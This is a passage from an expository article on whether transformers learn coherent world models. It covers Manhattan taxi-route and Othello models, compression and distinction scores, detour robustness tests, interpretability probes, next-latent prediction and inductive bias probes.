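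The full test is also very strict because the continuations are long. Suppose the 30 continuations average 60 tokens. The pair then passes only if all 1,800 tokens clear the threshold after the second history. If failures were independent, a failure rate of one in about 2,600 tokens would lower the score to 0.5. Real failures probably cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a score of 0.5 is compatible with a rate of disagreement per token too low to show up in a next-token score rounded to two decimals.

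A model that had recovered the map would have no such failures, however long the continuations, so the score does establish that the random-walk model has not recovered it. It doesn't establish when the model goes wrong. The model might treat the two histories as leading to different corners from the start. It might also treat them as leading to the same corner, and lose its way 40 turns later on only one of the two routes. Both count as fragmenting, because the definition covers the entire future. The perfect one-token score fits the second possibility better, but doesn't settle the matter, since the model could also mistake the corner for another with the same exits. (Beckmann and colleagues later examined this question from inside the model.)

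### Drawing the implied map

Scores like these don't give much of an idea of what a model's errors look like, so Vafa and colleagues also drew maps. For each model, they picked 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and sampled one route per pair. They kept the real intersections in their real positions and started with no streets. Their algorithm then goes through the routes one at a time, reading each from its origin, one direction after another:

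1. If the new map already has a street that leaves the current intersection in this direction, the algorithm follows it.
2. If there is no such street and the intersection already has the maximum number of streets, the algorithm abandons the route.
3. If there is room and Manhattan really has such a street, the algorithm adds it.
4. If Manhattan has no such street, the algorithm considers every intersection within a maximum distance. It adds a false street to the one from which the rest of the route can continue for the most steps.

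The algorithm also counts a route as a failure if it does not end at its destination. The maximum number of streets per intersection was 4, as in the real map, or 8, one for each compass direction. The maximum length of a false street was half a mile or a mile.

A false street appears only where a route leaves the real network, so a model that made no errors would produce a map of real streets. The resulting maps are full of false streets, and many of these, like the flyovers, are physically impossible.

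The odd shapes come partly from the algorithm. When the model turns north-west at a corner with no such exit, the turn is the only recorded error. The algorithm chooses where the false street leads by assuming that the taxi really is at that corner and that the rest of the route makes sense from somewhere nearby. A model that had a perfect map but had lost track of where the taxi was would also make turns that are impossible at the taxi's true position, and the algorithm would draw false streets for these too.

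Vafa and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the model has the right map but makes occasional random errors when it generates routes. They took legal routes and, in some of them, replaced one direction with a random one. They matched the share of corrupted routes to each model's share of invalid routes, which was 25% for shortest paths, 35% for noisy shortest paths and 20% for random walks. The map drawn from corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the random-walk model's map, so isolated random errors cannot explain the model's invalid routes.

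The control does not cover errors that affect the rest of the route. After its one wrong label, a corrupted route continues from the correct next intersection. The algorithm can usually connect the false street to that intersection, so the rest of the route fits and the only error on the map is a real street with the wrong label. If a model loses its position, many of its later turns may also be wrong, and adding one false street will not make the route fit the map.

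Many routes did not fit on any map that the algorithm could draw:

| Routes that the algorithm could not place, out of 6,400 | Up to 4 streets, half a mile | Up to 8 streets, half a mile | Up to 4 streets, one mile | Up to 8 streets, one mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1,513 | 1,435 | 1,334 | 1,174 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 2,213 | 1,869 | 1,935 | 1,702 |
| Random walks | 1,987 | 1,491 | 1,905 | 1,323 |

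Some failures are unavoidable with any algorithm. If two routes each go one block east from the same corner but supposedly arrive at different intersections, no map with one eastward exit per corner can contain both.

The strictest limits also exclude legal routes. About 20% of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes were invalid, or some 1,280, but the algorithm failed to place 1,987, so several hundred of these must have been legal. A legal route fails if it needs a street that is not yet on the new map, at an intersection that already has four streets. At least one of those four must be false, since no real intersection has more than four. Raising the limit to eight allows a street in every direction, and it let the algorithm place about 500 more routes at half a mile and almost 600 more at a mile.

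A route can be invalid without containing an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the random-walk model on random pairs of origins and destinations, it reached the destination in 81% of trips and made an illegal turn in 8.5%. In the remaining trips, roughly one in ten, the taxi kept to real streets but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. They also found that the random pairs were unusually far apart, with a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data.

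To check whether the unusual pairs had made the maps incoherent, Vafa and colleagues drew new maps from 50,000 routes between pairs like those in training. More than 95% of these routes were legal, and the maps looked just as incoherent. However, the algorithm never removes a street, so each new error makes the map worse. Even a 3% error rate would produce 1,500 invalid routes out of 50,000, more than the random-walk model produced in the original 6,400. The maps are good evidence of where errors occur and what kind they are, but a poor guide to how often they occur. Comparing models is also difficult, because the random-walk model takes longer routes, which by itself adds streets to its map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) still applies the algorithm to the same random walks to compare ways of training a model.

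### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the errors matter in practice, by forcing the models off their chosen routes. A model receives a pair of origin and destination from the test set and gives directions, always with its top-ranked token. Before each step, there is a fixed probability that the tester replaces this token with another. In a *random detour*, the replacement is any legal turn, chosen at random. In an *adversarial detour*, it is the legal turn that the model ranks lowest. The tester allows a detour only if the taxi can still reach its destination within the limit of 100 moves, so a navigator with the true map would always succeed. The table gives the share of valid routes:

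| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
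| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors go up to 0.05, which corresponds to about 100 routes per entry, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

One detour seems to be enough to make the shortest-paths model fail. Its training routes average 38 turns. If the tester replaces each turn with a detour with a probability of 1%, about 68% of routes of that length contain no detour. At that rate, the model completed 69% of its routes with random detours and 66% with adversarial ones, so it must have failed on nearly every route that contained a detour.

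Part of the reason is that a detour produces a history unlike any in the shortest-paths model's training data, because a shortest route never doubles back. The random-walk model was trained on billions of random steps, so a random detour resembles its training data. It still completed 97% of its routes when the tester replaced half of its turns.

At a detour rate of 75%, even the random-walk model often failed, completing 74% of its routes with random detours and 51% with adversarial ones. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the adversarial test at this rate with 10,000 pairs and measured a higher success rate, 63.6%. The model made an illegal turn in 25.6% of the trips and stopped in the wrong place in another 10.7%, so almost a third of the failures involved no illegal turn.

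Vafa and colleagues take these results as support for their scores, because the model with the best compression and distinction scores, the random-walk model, is also the most robust. This support is weak, because there are only three models, one is far better than the others, and the probe ranks that model first too. The results also don't show that fragmenting by itself makes a model fragile. The random-walk model fails the compression test on half of all pairs, but it handles detours almost perfectly until they outnumber its own choices.

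## What goes wrong inside the Manhattan models, and whether other training helps

The random-walk model's compression score does not show whether the model already has the taxi's location wrong at the end of a history or loses track of it later, during the continuation. To find out, Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's internal activity. The model has 48 layers and keeps a list of 1,600 numbers for each token it has read. Each layer adds to these lists, and the final step turns the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so two lists can point in similar or different directions.

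### Reading the position and the streets

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the model's activity over moments in training rides when the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average. The resulting direction is the intersection's code. To read the taxi's position at a new moment, they picked the intersection whose average activity was closest to the current activity. At layer 18, this was correct at 99.7% of about 202,000 moments from other rides. A trained linear probe was correct 98.1% of the time.

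They also scored each intersection separately, because an overall average can hide intersections that the method always misses. Of the 4,497 intersections that appeared in another 6,000 rides, 99.6% were read correctly at least 90% of the time. The worst was read correctly 78% of the time.

Besides distinguishing intersections, a street map must record each one's exits and where they lead. The codes contain the exits. When the researchers passed each intersection's average activity through the model's output step and counted every turn with a probability above 1% as legal, they got exactly the right set of exits for 99.4% of intersections. To find out whether the activity also encodes where the exits lead, they trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Each probe takes the activity at one moment in a ride and predicts the code of the intersection that a turn in its direction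 would reach. The researchers kept a quarter of the starting intersections out of the training. From these, the probes found the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal turns, including turns that the taxi did not take. With shuffled answers, they were right 0.03% of the time.

The probes may account for some of this success. The codes also contain the intersections' latitude and longitude, which a linear formula recovers very accurately, so a probe might do fairly well just by learning that a turn to the north moves the code one block north. In a second test, which needs no trained probe, the researchers inserted an intersection's code into the model, fed it a turn and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct one came first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. But in a smaller model that they followed through training, the top-five score on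 this test fell from 59% to 32% over the last nine-tenths of the run while the model's navigation kept improving, so they prefer the probe. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the activity encodes most of the street network, though neither establishes this for every street.

### Moving the encoded position

To test whether the model uses the position code, Beckmann and colleagues changed it. They picked a destination and two intersections, X and T, each one move away from the destination in a different direction. The taxi reached X in a single move. At that token, in layer 11, they subtracted the code of X and added the code of T, each at 1.5 times its normal strength. If the code guides the next turn, the model should choose the turn that leads from T to the destination, even though the taxi is at X.

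In the 200 cases they used to choose the strength of the edit, the model did so 93.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they used the codes of random intersections and never without the edit. They then ran all 24,877 suitable cases. The edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, and every time for 65.8%. Directions taken from the linear probe worked at most 59.0% of the time, even though the probe reads the position almost as well.

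The edit shows that the code influences the model's choice, but only in an easy situation, one move into a trip and one move from its end. Longer trips also depend on the position codes of earlier tokens. When the researchers erased those codes in rides of about 30 moves, they could read the current position only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Keeping only the most recent earlier position raised this to 60.0%, and keeping the last six raised it to 91.7%. Erasing the codes for the earlier moves made almost no difference. The model seems to update a running position rather than retrace the route from the origin at every turn. An error can spread from one position to the next, but several correct earlier positions can repair it.

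### Thousands of codes in a few hundred dimensions

A 1,600-dimensional space can hold at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but the model has codes for 4,516 intersections, so some of them must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions, with some overlap, is called *superposition*. The model packs its codes more tightly than it has to, with 90% of the variation among them in 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's code is at an angle of 48° to its nearest neighbour. Activating one code therefore partly activates others, which is harmless as long as the correct one is clearly the strongest.

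The codes for two intersections are close together mainly when the intersections have the same legal turns, and their distance on the map matters less. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the codes in each of the 104 groups of intersections with identical legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the code is closer to its own group's average than to any other group's.

Much of this comes from training on random walks, where the next turn is a random exit from the current intersection. A model that knows the available exits can already predict the next token well, even if it can't tell that intersection from others like it. The smaller model that the researchers followed learned the exits first. After 3,000 of its 300,000 updates, its codes gave the right exits for 98% of intersections, but only 22% could be identified reliably. The individual codes separated later, but most of the grouping remained.

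*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a transformer trained on random walks over much smaller street networks, 4 × 4 grids. Activity in the middle layers formed a map with two axes, but activity in the last layers grouped the squares by available moves. The four corners stayed apart, the edge squares clustered by the directions they allow, and the central squares, which allow all four directions, merged into one cluster.

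In Myhill–Nerode terms, this grouping puts together states that allow the same continuations of length one. If the model confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, so a next-token test doesn't detect the confusion. The confusion becomes visible only if it lasts until the legal turns along the routes from the two corners differ.

### How the taxi gets lost

Whether this happens depends largely on the strength of the true intersection's code and the amount of noise, meaning activity along the codes of other intersections. Beckmann and colleagues had the model generate rides between random pairs of intersections and examined 1,681 illegal turns. For each turn, they removed the noise from the position code, left the true intersection's code unchanged, and measured how much of the probability on illegal turns disappeared.

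| Internal activity just before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest code belongs to a wrong intersection and overlaps with the true one | 25% | 80% |
| The true code is strongest, but weaker wrong codes add illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| The strongest code belongs to a wrong intersection and hardly overlaps with the true one | 29% | 63% |
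| A signal to give up and stop is active, and the position code is noisy | 16% | 74% |

For most of the remaining illegal turns, the model had given all illegal turns together a probability below 0.1%, but sampling happened to pick one. When the researchers deliberately weakened the true code and added noise in rides that were going well, the model began to choose illegal turns.

The true code tends to be weaker when the destination is far away, and it is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such moments make up 0.1% of rides like those in training and 5.4% of rides between random pairs, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns in the random-pair rides. In the adversarial detours, a single forced turn does not noticeably disturb the position code, but dozens of them also leave the taxi far from its destination late in the trip.

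Some routes fail without any illegal turn, through a different mechanism. The model's activity also encodes the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, the model reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away 23% of the time, down from 94%, but more than 99% of its turns were still legal.

### Where the compression failures arise

For the compression test, the researchers inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed. In every pair, including those that failed, both histories decoded to the correct shared intersection.

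They then tested whether the continuation was to blame. They took 60 pairs of 12-move histories and changed nothing but the destination token, which moved the end of the trip closer or farther away:

| Distance to the destination (moves) | Median length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
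| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Both histories decoded correctly in 419 of the 420 combinations of pair and destination, but the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Length can't be the whole explanation, although Beckmann and colleagues describe the experiment as lengthening the continuations. Length hardly changes in the last three rows, while the score drops from 0.700 to 0.167 and illegal turns become about eight times as common. The taxi's distance from its destination does change in those rows, and that distance is also what weakens the position code.

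About 28% of the continuations that the researchers sampled for the test left the street network. A pair of histories fails if the model generates an illegal turn after the first history and gives that turn a probability of at most 1% after the second. The mistake in such a case is the turn generated after the first history, since the model is correct to give it a low probability after the second.

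These results answer most of the question the original score left open. In the inspected pairs, the errors arise along the continuation, but they still count as fragmentation. Two histories that decode to the same corner can still differ inside the model, because decoding shows only the strongest code at the latest token. The model also uses earlier codes, which differ between the two routes.

If a weak position code causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. The researchers therefore added the code of the true intersection in layer 11 after every move, for as long as the ride stayed legal:

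| Test | Unedited model | With the true position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Routes completed with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit prevented about two-thirds of the failures in the first test, but only a quarter in the second and a third in the third. It is a crude repair that strengthens the true code in one layer and leaves the noise in place, so the remaining failures may have the same cause, other causes or both. The experiment shows that a weak position code contributes to the low compression score, but not that it accounts for most of the shortfall.

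A high compression score can also mislead. After only 200 training updates, the smaller model scored 0.404, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. Its score had fallen to zero by 1,500 updates and ended at 0.484, when 95% of rides stayed on real streets. A model that has learned almost nothing can accept the same wrong continuations after both histories, much like the know-nothing predictor in the column game. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a high score is informative only if the model also navigates reasonably well.

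The random-walk model is still unreliable. It turns onto nonexistent streets, so it has not recovered the automaton, however good its internal map is. But the new evidence suggests that the tangled map drawn from its routes is not an accurate picture of what it has stored.

### The shortest-path models

The same defence does not apply to the two models trained on efficient routes. By the same criterion, 99.6% of intersections could be read from the random-walk model, but only 12.7% from the shortest-paths model and 17.1% from the noisy-paths model. The street probe found the correct next intersection 23.5% of the time for the shortest-paths model and 12.2% for the noisy-paths model.

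These figures seem to contradict the original linear probes, which read the position from both models more than 90% of the time. The difference is partly due to the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-paths model, a trained probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, while comparison with average activity did so 53.9% of the time. The activity therefore contains the position, but in a form that simple averages often miss. Editing the position with the probe's directions also had less influence on the next turn than editing it with the averaged codes. When Beckmann and colleagues made these edits, the model took the intended turn in 20.5% of cases with the probe's directions and 35.5% with the averaged codes, compared with 2.5% without an edit.

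Both models have a working goal compass, only slightly less accurate than the random-walk model's. This fits their training, since a model can imitate many efficient routes by heading towards the destination.

The grid experiments also point to the training data. Baumgartner and colleagues used the same 12-layer design for a model trained on random walks and for models that had to find shortest paths after seeing a walk through the grid. They then erased the activity for all earlier direction tokens, starting at different layers. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the random-walk model failed when the erasure started in the early layers but was always right when it started at layer 8, so by then the model had stored the position elsewhere. The shortest-path models depended on the direction tokens throughout. Additional training with random walks as input made one of them generalize better but did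 not remove the dependence. The models also had different tasks, so the data may not be the only cause, and a grid of 16 squares is very different from Manhattan.

### Training the model to predict its own next state

Changing the training objective might also help. Standard training rewards a model for giving the right probabilities to the next token, but doesn't require it to summarize the history in one place. Because a transformer can look back at any earlier token, its newest internal state only has to contain enough for the next prediction, and the model can collect the rest later.

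In the duty roster from the first section, for example, suppose that whenever duty is allowed, a coin toss decides whether it happens. The chance of duty tomorrow is one half after both ddr and rd, so a transformer could have the same final state after both rosters and still predict perfectly. If tomorrow is a duty day, the prediction for the day after must differ, because ddrd allows another duty and rdd does not, but the transformer can look back and count the duty days at that point.

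*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* introduces *next-latent prediction*, which removes this option by training the transformer together with a small second network. Let h(s) be the transformer's final-layer state after history s. The second network receives h(s) and the next token a, but not the rest of the history, and must predict h(sa). If h(ddr) and h(rd) were identical, its predictions for h(ddrd) and h(rdd) would be identical too. At least one would be wrong, because those two states must give different probabilities for another duty. Training therefore pushes h(ddr) and h(rd) apart.

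The paper's theorem generalizes this. It assumes two conditions:

1. The model computes the true next-token probabilities from h(s).
2. The second network computes h(sa) correctly from h(s) and a.

Then h(s) contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future, because it gives the probabilities for the first token, and together with that token it gives the next state, which gives the probabilities for the second token, and so on to the end. The paper calls such a state a *belief state*. The second network does the same job as the rule δ in an automaton.

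The theorem rules out conflating histories whose futures have different probabilities, but it does not rule out fragmenting, because a state that stored the entire history word for word would satisfy both conditions. Any pressure to give equivalent histories the same state has to come from elsewhere, such as the limited size of the state or the simplicity of the second network. Compression precision measures fragmenting, so the theorem gives no guarantee about it, and the effect on it has to be measured.

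The method adds two terms to the usual training loss. One penalizes the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. It treats the actual state as a fixed target, because the transformer could otherwise make its states easy to predict by making them all alike. The other penalizes differences between the token probabilities that the predicted and actual states produce. For Manhattan, the second network was also trained to predict eight steps ahead, using its own predictions as input. That network is needed only during training, so the finished transformer works like any other.

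### Results on Manhattan

The researchers compared next-latent prediction with standard training and two other methods. In *multi-token prediction*, extra output heads predict tokens further ahead without receiving the tokens in between. In *joint token prediction*, the model also predicts several tokens ahead, but it receives the true tokens before each one. The researchers trained all four models on the random walks, each with 48 layers and 384 numbers per token instead of 1,600.

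| Training | Valid routes | Compression score | Effective dimensions | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
| Joint token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 216 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

The effective dimensions measure how many independent directions the model's states use. Next-latent prediction did best, or tied for best, in every column. Multi-token prediction handled detours just as well and used almost as few dimensions, but its compression score was slightly below that of standard training. Joint token prediction did marginally better than standard training on detours, with half the compression score. In the original study, the model with the best scores was also the most robust, but among these four models the compression score was a poor guide to robustness.

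According to the paper, joint token prediction might fail to produce a belief state because it is guaranteed to produce one only if the probabilities of the next few tokens determine the probabilities of everything after them. Here the model predicted nine tokens at a time. Two taxis at the same corner with different, distant destinations have very similar probabilities for their next nine moves, so this training does little to make the model separate them. That would explain why the model conflates states better than it would explain why the model fragments them, and the low compression score remains unexplained.

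Multi-token prediction is now a common part of language-model training (Teoh, 2026), so how it affects a model's states matters beyond taxi routes. Teoh's paper, *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, finds that part of the method's training signal is mostly noise and interferes with learning, more so in larger models. Those experiments are on language, and whether removing the noise would help on street maps is an open question.

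*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting distant tokens can teach a model shortcuts that do not exist. The paper demonstrates this with a tiny linear model trained on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. With ordinary training, the model learned only the steps it had seen. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a step from A to D because D leads to E just as C does, even though the step from A to D never occurs. On random graphs with 100 nodes, the probability that transformers gave to legal steps fell from 99.5% to 98.5% as the prediction distance grew from one token to four.

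Their remedy, *latent semantic enhancement*, makes the state predicted for a later step resemble the state that the model actually has once it has read the true tokens up to that point. This is close to next-latent prediction, but the network that makes the prediction does not receive the tokens in between, so the belief-state theorem does not apply. On the random graphs, it brought the probability of legal steps back up to 99.0%. For Manhattan, they used the shortest routes:

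| Training | Similarity of internal states | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.693 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Multi-token, 8 ahead | 0.820 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Enhanced, 4 ahead | 0.791 | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 72.7% |
| Enhanced, 8 ahead | 0.851 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

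The first column compares the model's states after two histories that reach the same intersection with the same destination. These states became much more alike, but compression precision rose only from 0.108 to 0.143. With 1,000 pairs per score, that increase is about twice the standard error of the difference. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, which is more than three times the standard error for that difference, so the clearest change among the behavioural scores was a decline. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between merging histories that share a future and keeping different states apart.

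The gain on detours is also small in absolute terms. Only about a third of these routes contain a detour, so even the best model failed on most routes with one.

### One score, several tests

The published scores cannot be used to rank all these models, because their training and tests differed. The model with a compression score of 0.143 was trained on shortest routes, while the one with 0.71 was trained on random walks. Even on random walks, models with standard training scored 0.50 in the original study and 0.65 in the comparison with next-latent prediction. The models in the comparison made six passes through the data instead of one, and their test was easier because it included only trips whose shortest route has at most 50 moves.

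The researchers set this limit because random walks give a model little practice in planning long trips, and they wanted errors to reflect a faulty map instead of poor planning. But most of the compression failures occur on trips of more than 50 moves, as the experiment with shifted destinations showed. Leaving these trips out can raise the score even if the model is no better.

Beckmann and colleagues also ran the original code on two of the smaller models, which allows a fairer comparison:

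| Model trained on random walks | Compression, trips up to 50 moves | Compression, original code | Routes completed with 75% adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, standard training | – | 0.524 | 63.1% |
| Small, standard training | 0.65 | 0.523 | 77.5% |
| Small, next-latent prediction | 0.71 | 0.556 | 78.5% |

Next-latent prediction raises the compression score from 0.523 to 0.556 when measured with the original code, about half the published gain. If both scores rest on roughly 1,900 pairs, as the large model's does, the difference is about two standard errors. The advantage on detours shrinks from ten percentage points to one, although the earlier test used random detours and this one used adversarial detours. The gain inside the model is clearer, with the street probe's accuracy rising from 81.9% to 94.8%, as one would expect from training a model to predict where each move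 leads.

Comparing the two models with standard training casts doubt on the idea that compression failures come mainly from losing the position. On rides between random pairs, the strongest position code belonged to a wrong intersection at 1.52% of steps in the large model and at 0.56% in the small one. The small model also completed many more routes with detours. It should therefore have had the higher compression score, but the two scores are practically identical. The acceptance threshold may explain this. A pair fails if even one token has a probability just above 1% after one history and just below it after the other, which can happen in a model that rarely loses the position.

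The small model may navigate better because it trained longer, processing about 28 billion tokens while the large one processed fewer than 5 billion. But replacing shortest routes with random walks made more difference than any change of size, training length or objective. Beckmann and colleagues expect better data to help further, and suggest training on rides that are still far from their destination after 60 moves.

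## Othello and lattice walks: treating equal states alike

In Manhattan, the model trained on random walks did far better than the models trained on efficient routes. The board game Othello allows a similar comparison. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer on tournament games and another on random legal moves.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two white and two black discs in the centre. Black goes first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The model's input for each game is a list of the squares played, at most 60, with no record of colours or flips. The state consists of the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, so recovering it means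 working out from the order of the moves which discs have flipped.

The tournament model was trained on about 112,000 games and the synthetic model on 20 million. On held-out games, the tournament model's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time and the synthetic model's 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain the low error rate. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the game tree, a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%. They also trained nonlinear probes to read the contents of each square. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time for the synthetic model and 9.4% for the tournament model.

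### Two move orders, one board

Vafa and colleagues took these two models and tested whether they treat different routes to one board alike. In the usual notation, with columns a to h and rows 1 to 8, suppose that white starts on d4 and e5 and black on e4 and d5. These two openings differ only in that black's second and third moves change places:

- f5 d6 **c3** d3 **c4**
- f5 d6 **c4** d3 **c3**

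In both openings, the disc on d4 starts white, turns black with black's second move, turns white again when white plays d3, and turns black with black's third move. Both end with black on c3, c4, d4, e4, e5 and f5, white on d3, d5 and d6, and white to play. The same continuations are legal after both openings.

Swapping moves doesn't always lead to the same board, because a different order can make a move illegal, or fill the same squares but leave some discs the other colour. To find pairs of move sequences that do reach the same board, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and collected the boards that occurred in at least two of them. They then picked one of these boards at random and used two different sequences that led to it. The rest of the compression test works as in Manhattan. For the distinction scores, they drew two different boards from games of the same length and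 estimated both the true boundary and the model's boundary from 30 sampled continuations each.

Random games diverge quickly, so two games out of 1,000 will rarely share a board after about the first ten moves. The compression test therefore covers almost only openings, and its continuations run through nearly the whole game.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
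|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model shows that ordinary next-token training can produce nearly perfect results on these tests. The tournament model failed on almost every pair of openings that led to the same board. In the original figures, the tournament model chose illegal moves about 500 times as often as the synthetic model, and its probe was wrong five times as often. These figures don't support Vafa and colleagues' claim that the older tests rate the two models about equally. The new scores separate the models more sharply but rank them in the same order.

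### Detours in Othello

Vafa and colleagues also repeated the detour test from Manhattan. The table gives the share of Othello games that stayed legal to the end:

| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tournament | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | Tournament | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
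| Adversarial | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The tournament model's perfect score without detours is odd, because if 5.17% of its moves were illegal and errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would be legal throughout. The score is probably perfect because an Othello game has no origin or destination to vary. A model that always plays its top-ranked move and meets no detours plays the same game every time, so the 1.00 may come from a single game.

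When each move has a 1% chance of a detour, about 55% of 60-move games contain none. If the model completes all of those, it must also have completed between a quarter and a third of the games with a detour to score 0.66 and 0.70. At 10%, a game has six detours on average, and the model almost never finished a game legally.

### Bad moves and illegal moves

Strong players avoid legal moves that lose the game. A model trained only on their games has little evidence to distinguish such a move from an illegal one, since both are missing from the data. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about training chess models on high-quality games.

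A perfect imitator of strong players rejects blunders even when they are legal, which lowers its distinction recall, just as efficient driving does in Manhattan. Its distinction precision can also fall, because a move that is legal on both boards may be good on only one. The imitator then accepts the move after one history and rejects it after the other, which counts as a false distinction.

The compression score is harder to explain by strategy. Both histories lead to the same board, so the best moves are the same, although the order of earlier moves might be evidence of how strong the players are. The acceptance threshold probably matters more. A model of strong play gives many legal moves a probability close to the 1% threshold, so a tiny difference between two histories can determine whether a move is accepted. When there are ten legal moves, a model of random play gives each a probability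 of about 10%, well above the threshold.

Strategy doesn't explain any of the failures after detours, because there the model only has to produce one legal move and produces an illegal one. But the detours lead to boards that strong players rarely reach, and the random openings in the compression test probably do too. The synthetic model's training data includes such positions throughout.

The synthetic model was also trained on almost 180 times as many games as the tournament model. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) attributes the tournament model's poor performance to its small number of games, and turns to chess because 16 million human games are easy to obtain. Because the two Othello models differ in both the kind and the number of games, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap in performance.

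### Testing how a model learns

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues ask whether a model respects and distinguishes states when it learns something new. A foundation model is trained on one broad task so that people can adapt it to many others, which makes its behaviour after adaptation important. Their test is called an *inductive bias probe*, where inductive bias means a learner's tendency to generalize from examples in one way and not another. The earlier tests and probes leave the trained model unchanged, but this one trains it further, or fine-tunes it.

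The procedure for Othello and similar domains has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each state to give it the label 0 or 1. All histories that lead to the same state get the same label.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled histories.
3. Have it predict labels for other histories.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

Because the labels are random, they are connected to the histories only through the state. A model that already organizes its knowledge by state should apply what it learns about one history to every other history that leads to the same state.

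Let φ(x) be the state after history x, and m_D(x) the label that the model predicts for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are averages over datasets and pairs of histories:

R-IB = average of [m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − average of [m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

The square brackets equal 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't. R-IB measures the bias towards respecting state, and D-IB measures the bias towards distinguishing it. A low R-IB resembles fragmenting, and a low D-IB resembles conflating.

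For an example, take a walker on a line of three positions who starts at position 1. The tokens are L for a step left, R for a step right and W for waiting. Suppose the coin tosses give position 2 the label 1 and position 3 the label 0, and the fine-tuned model makes these predictions:

| History | Position | True label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| WR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 3 | 0 | 0 |
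| RRW | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Two pairs of histories have equal positions. The predictions agree for R and WR but not for RR and RRW, so R-IB is 1/2. Of the four pairs with different positions, two have the same prediction, so D-IB is also 1/2. Both scores depend on which histories the model treats alike, not on the true labels, so a model that got every label backwards could still score perfectly.

If the coin tosses had given positions 2 and 3 the same label, even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of 0 for this dataset. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect.

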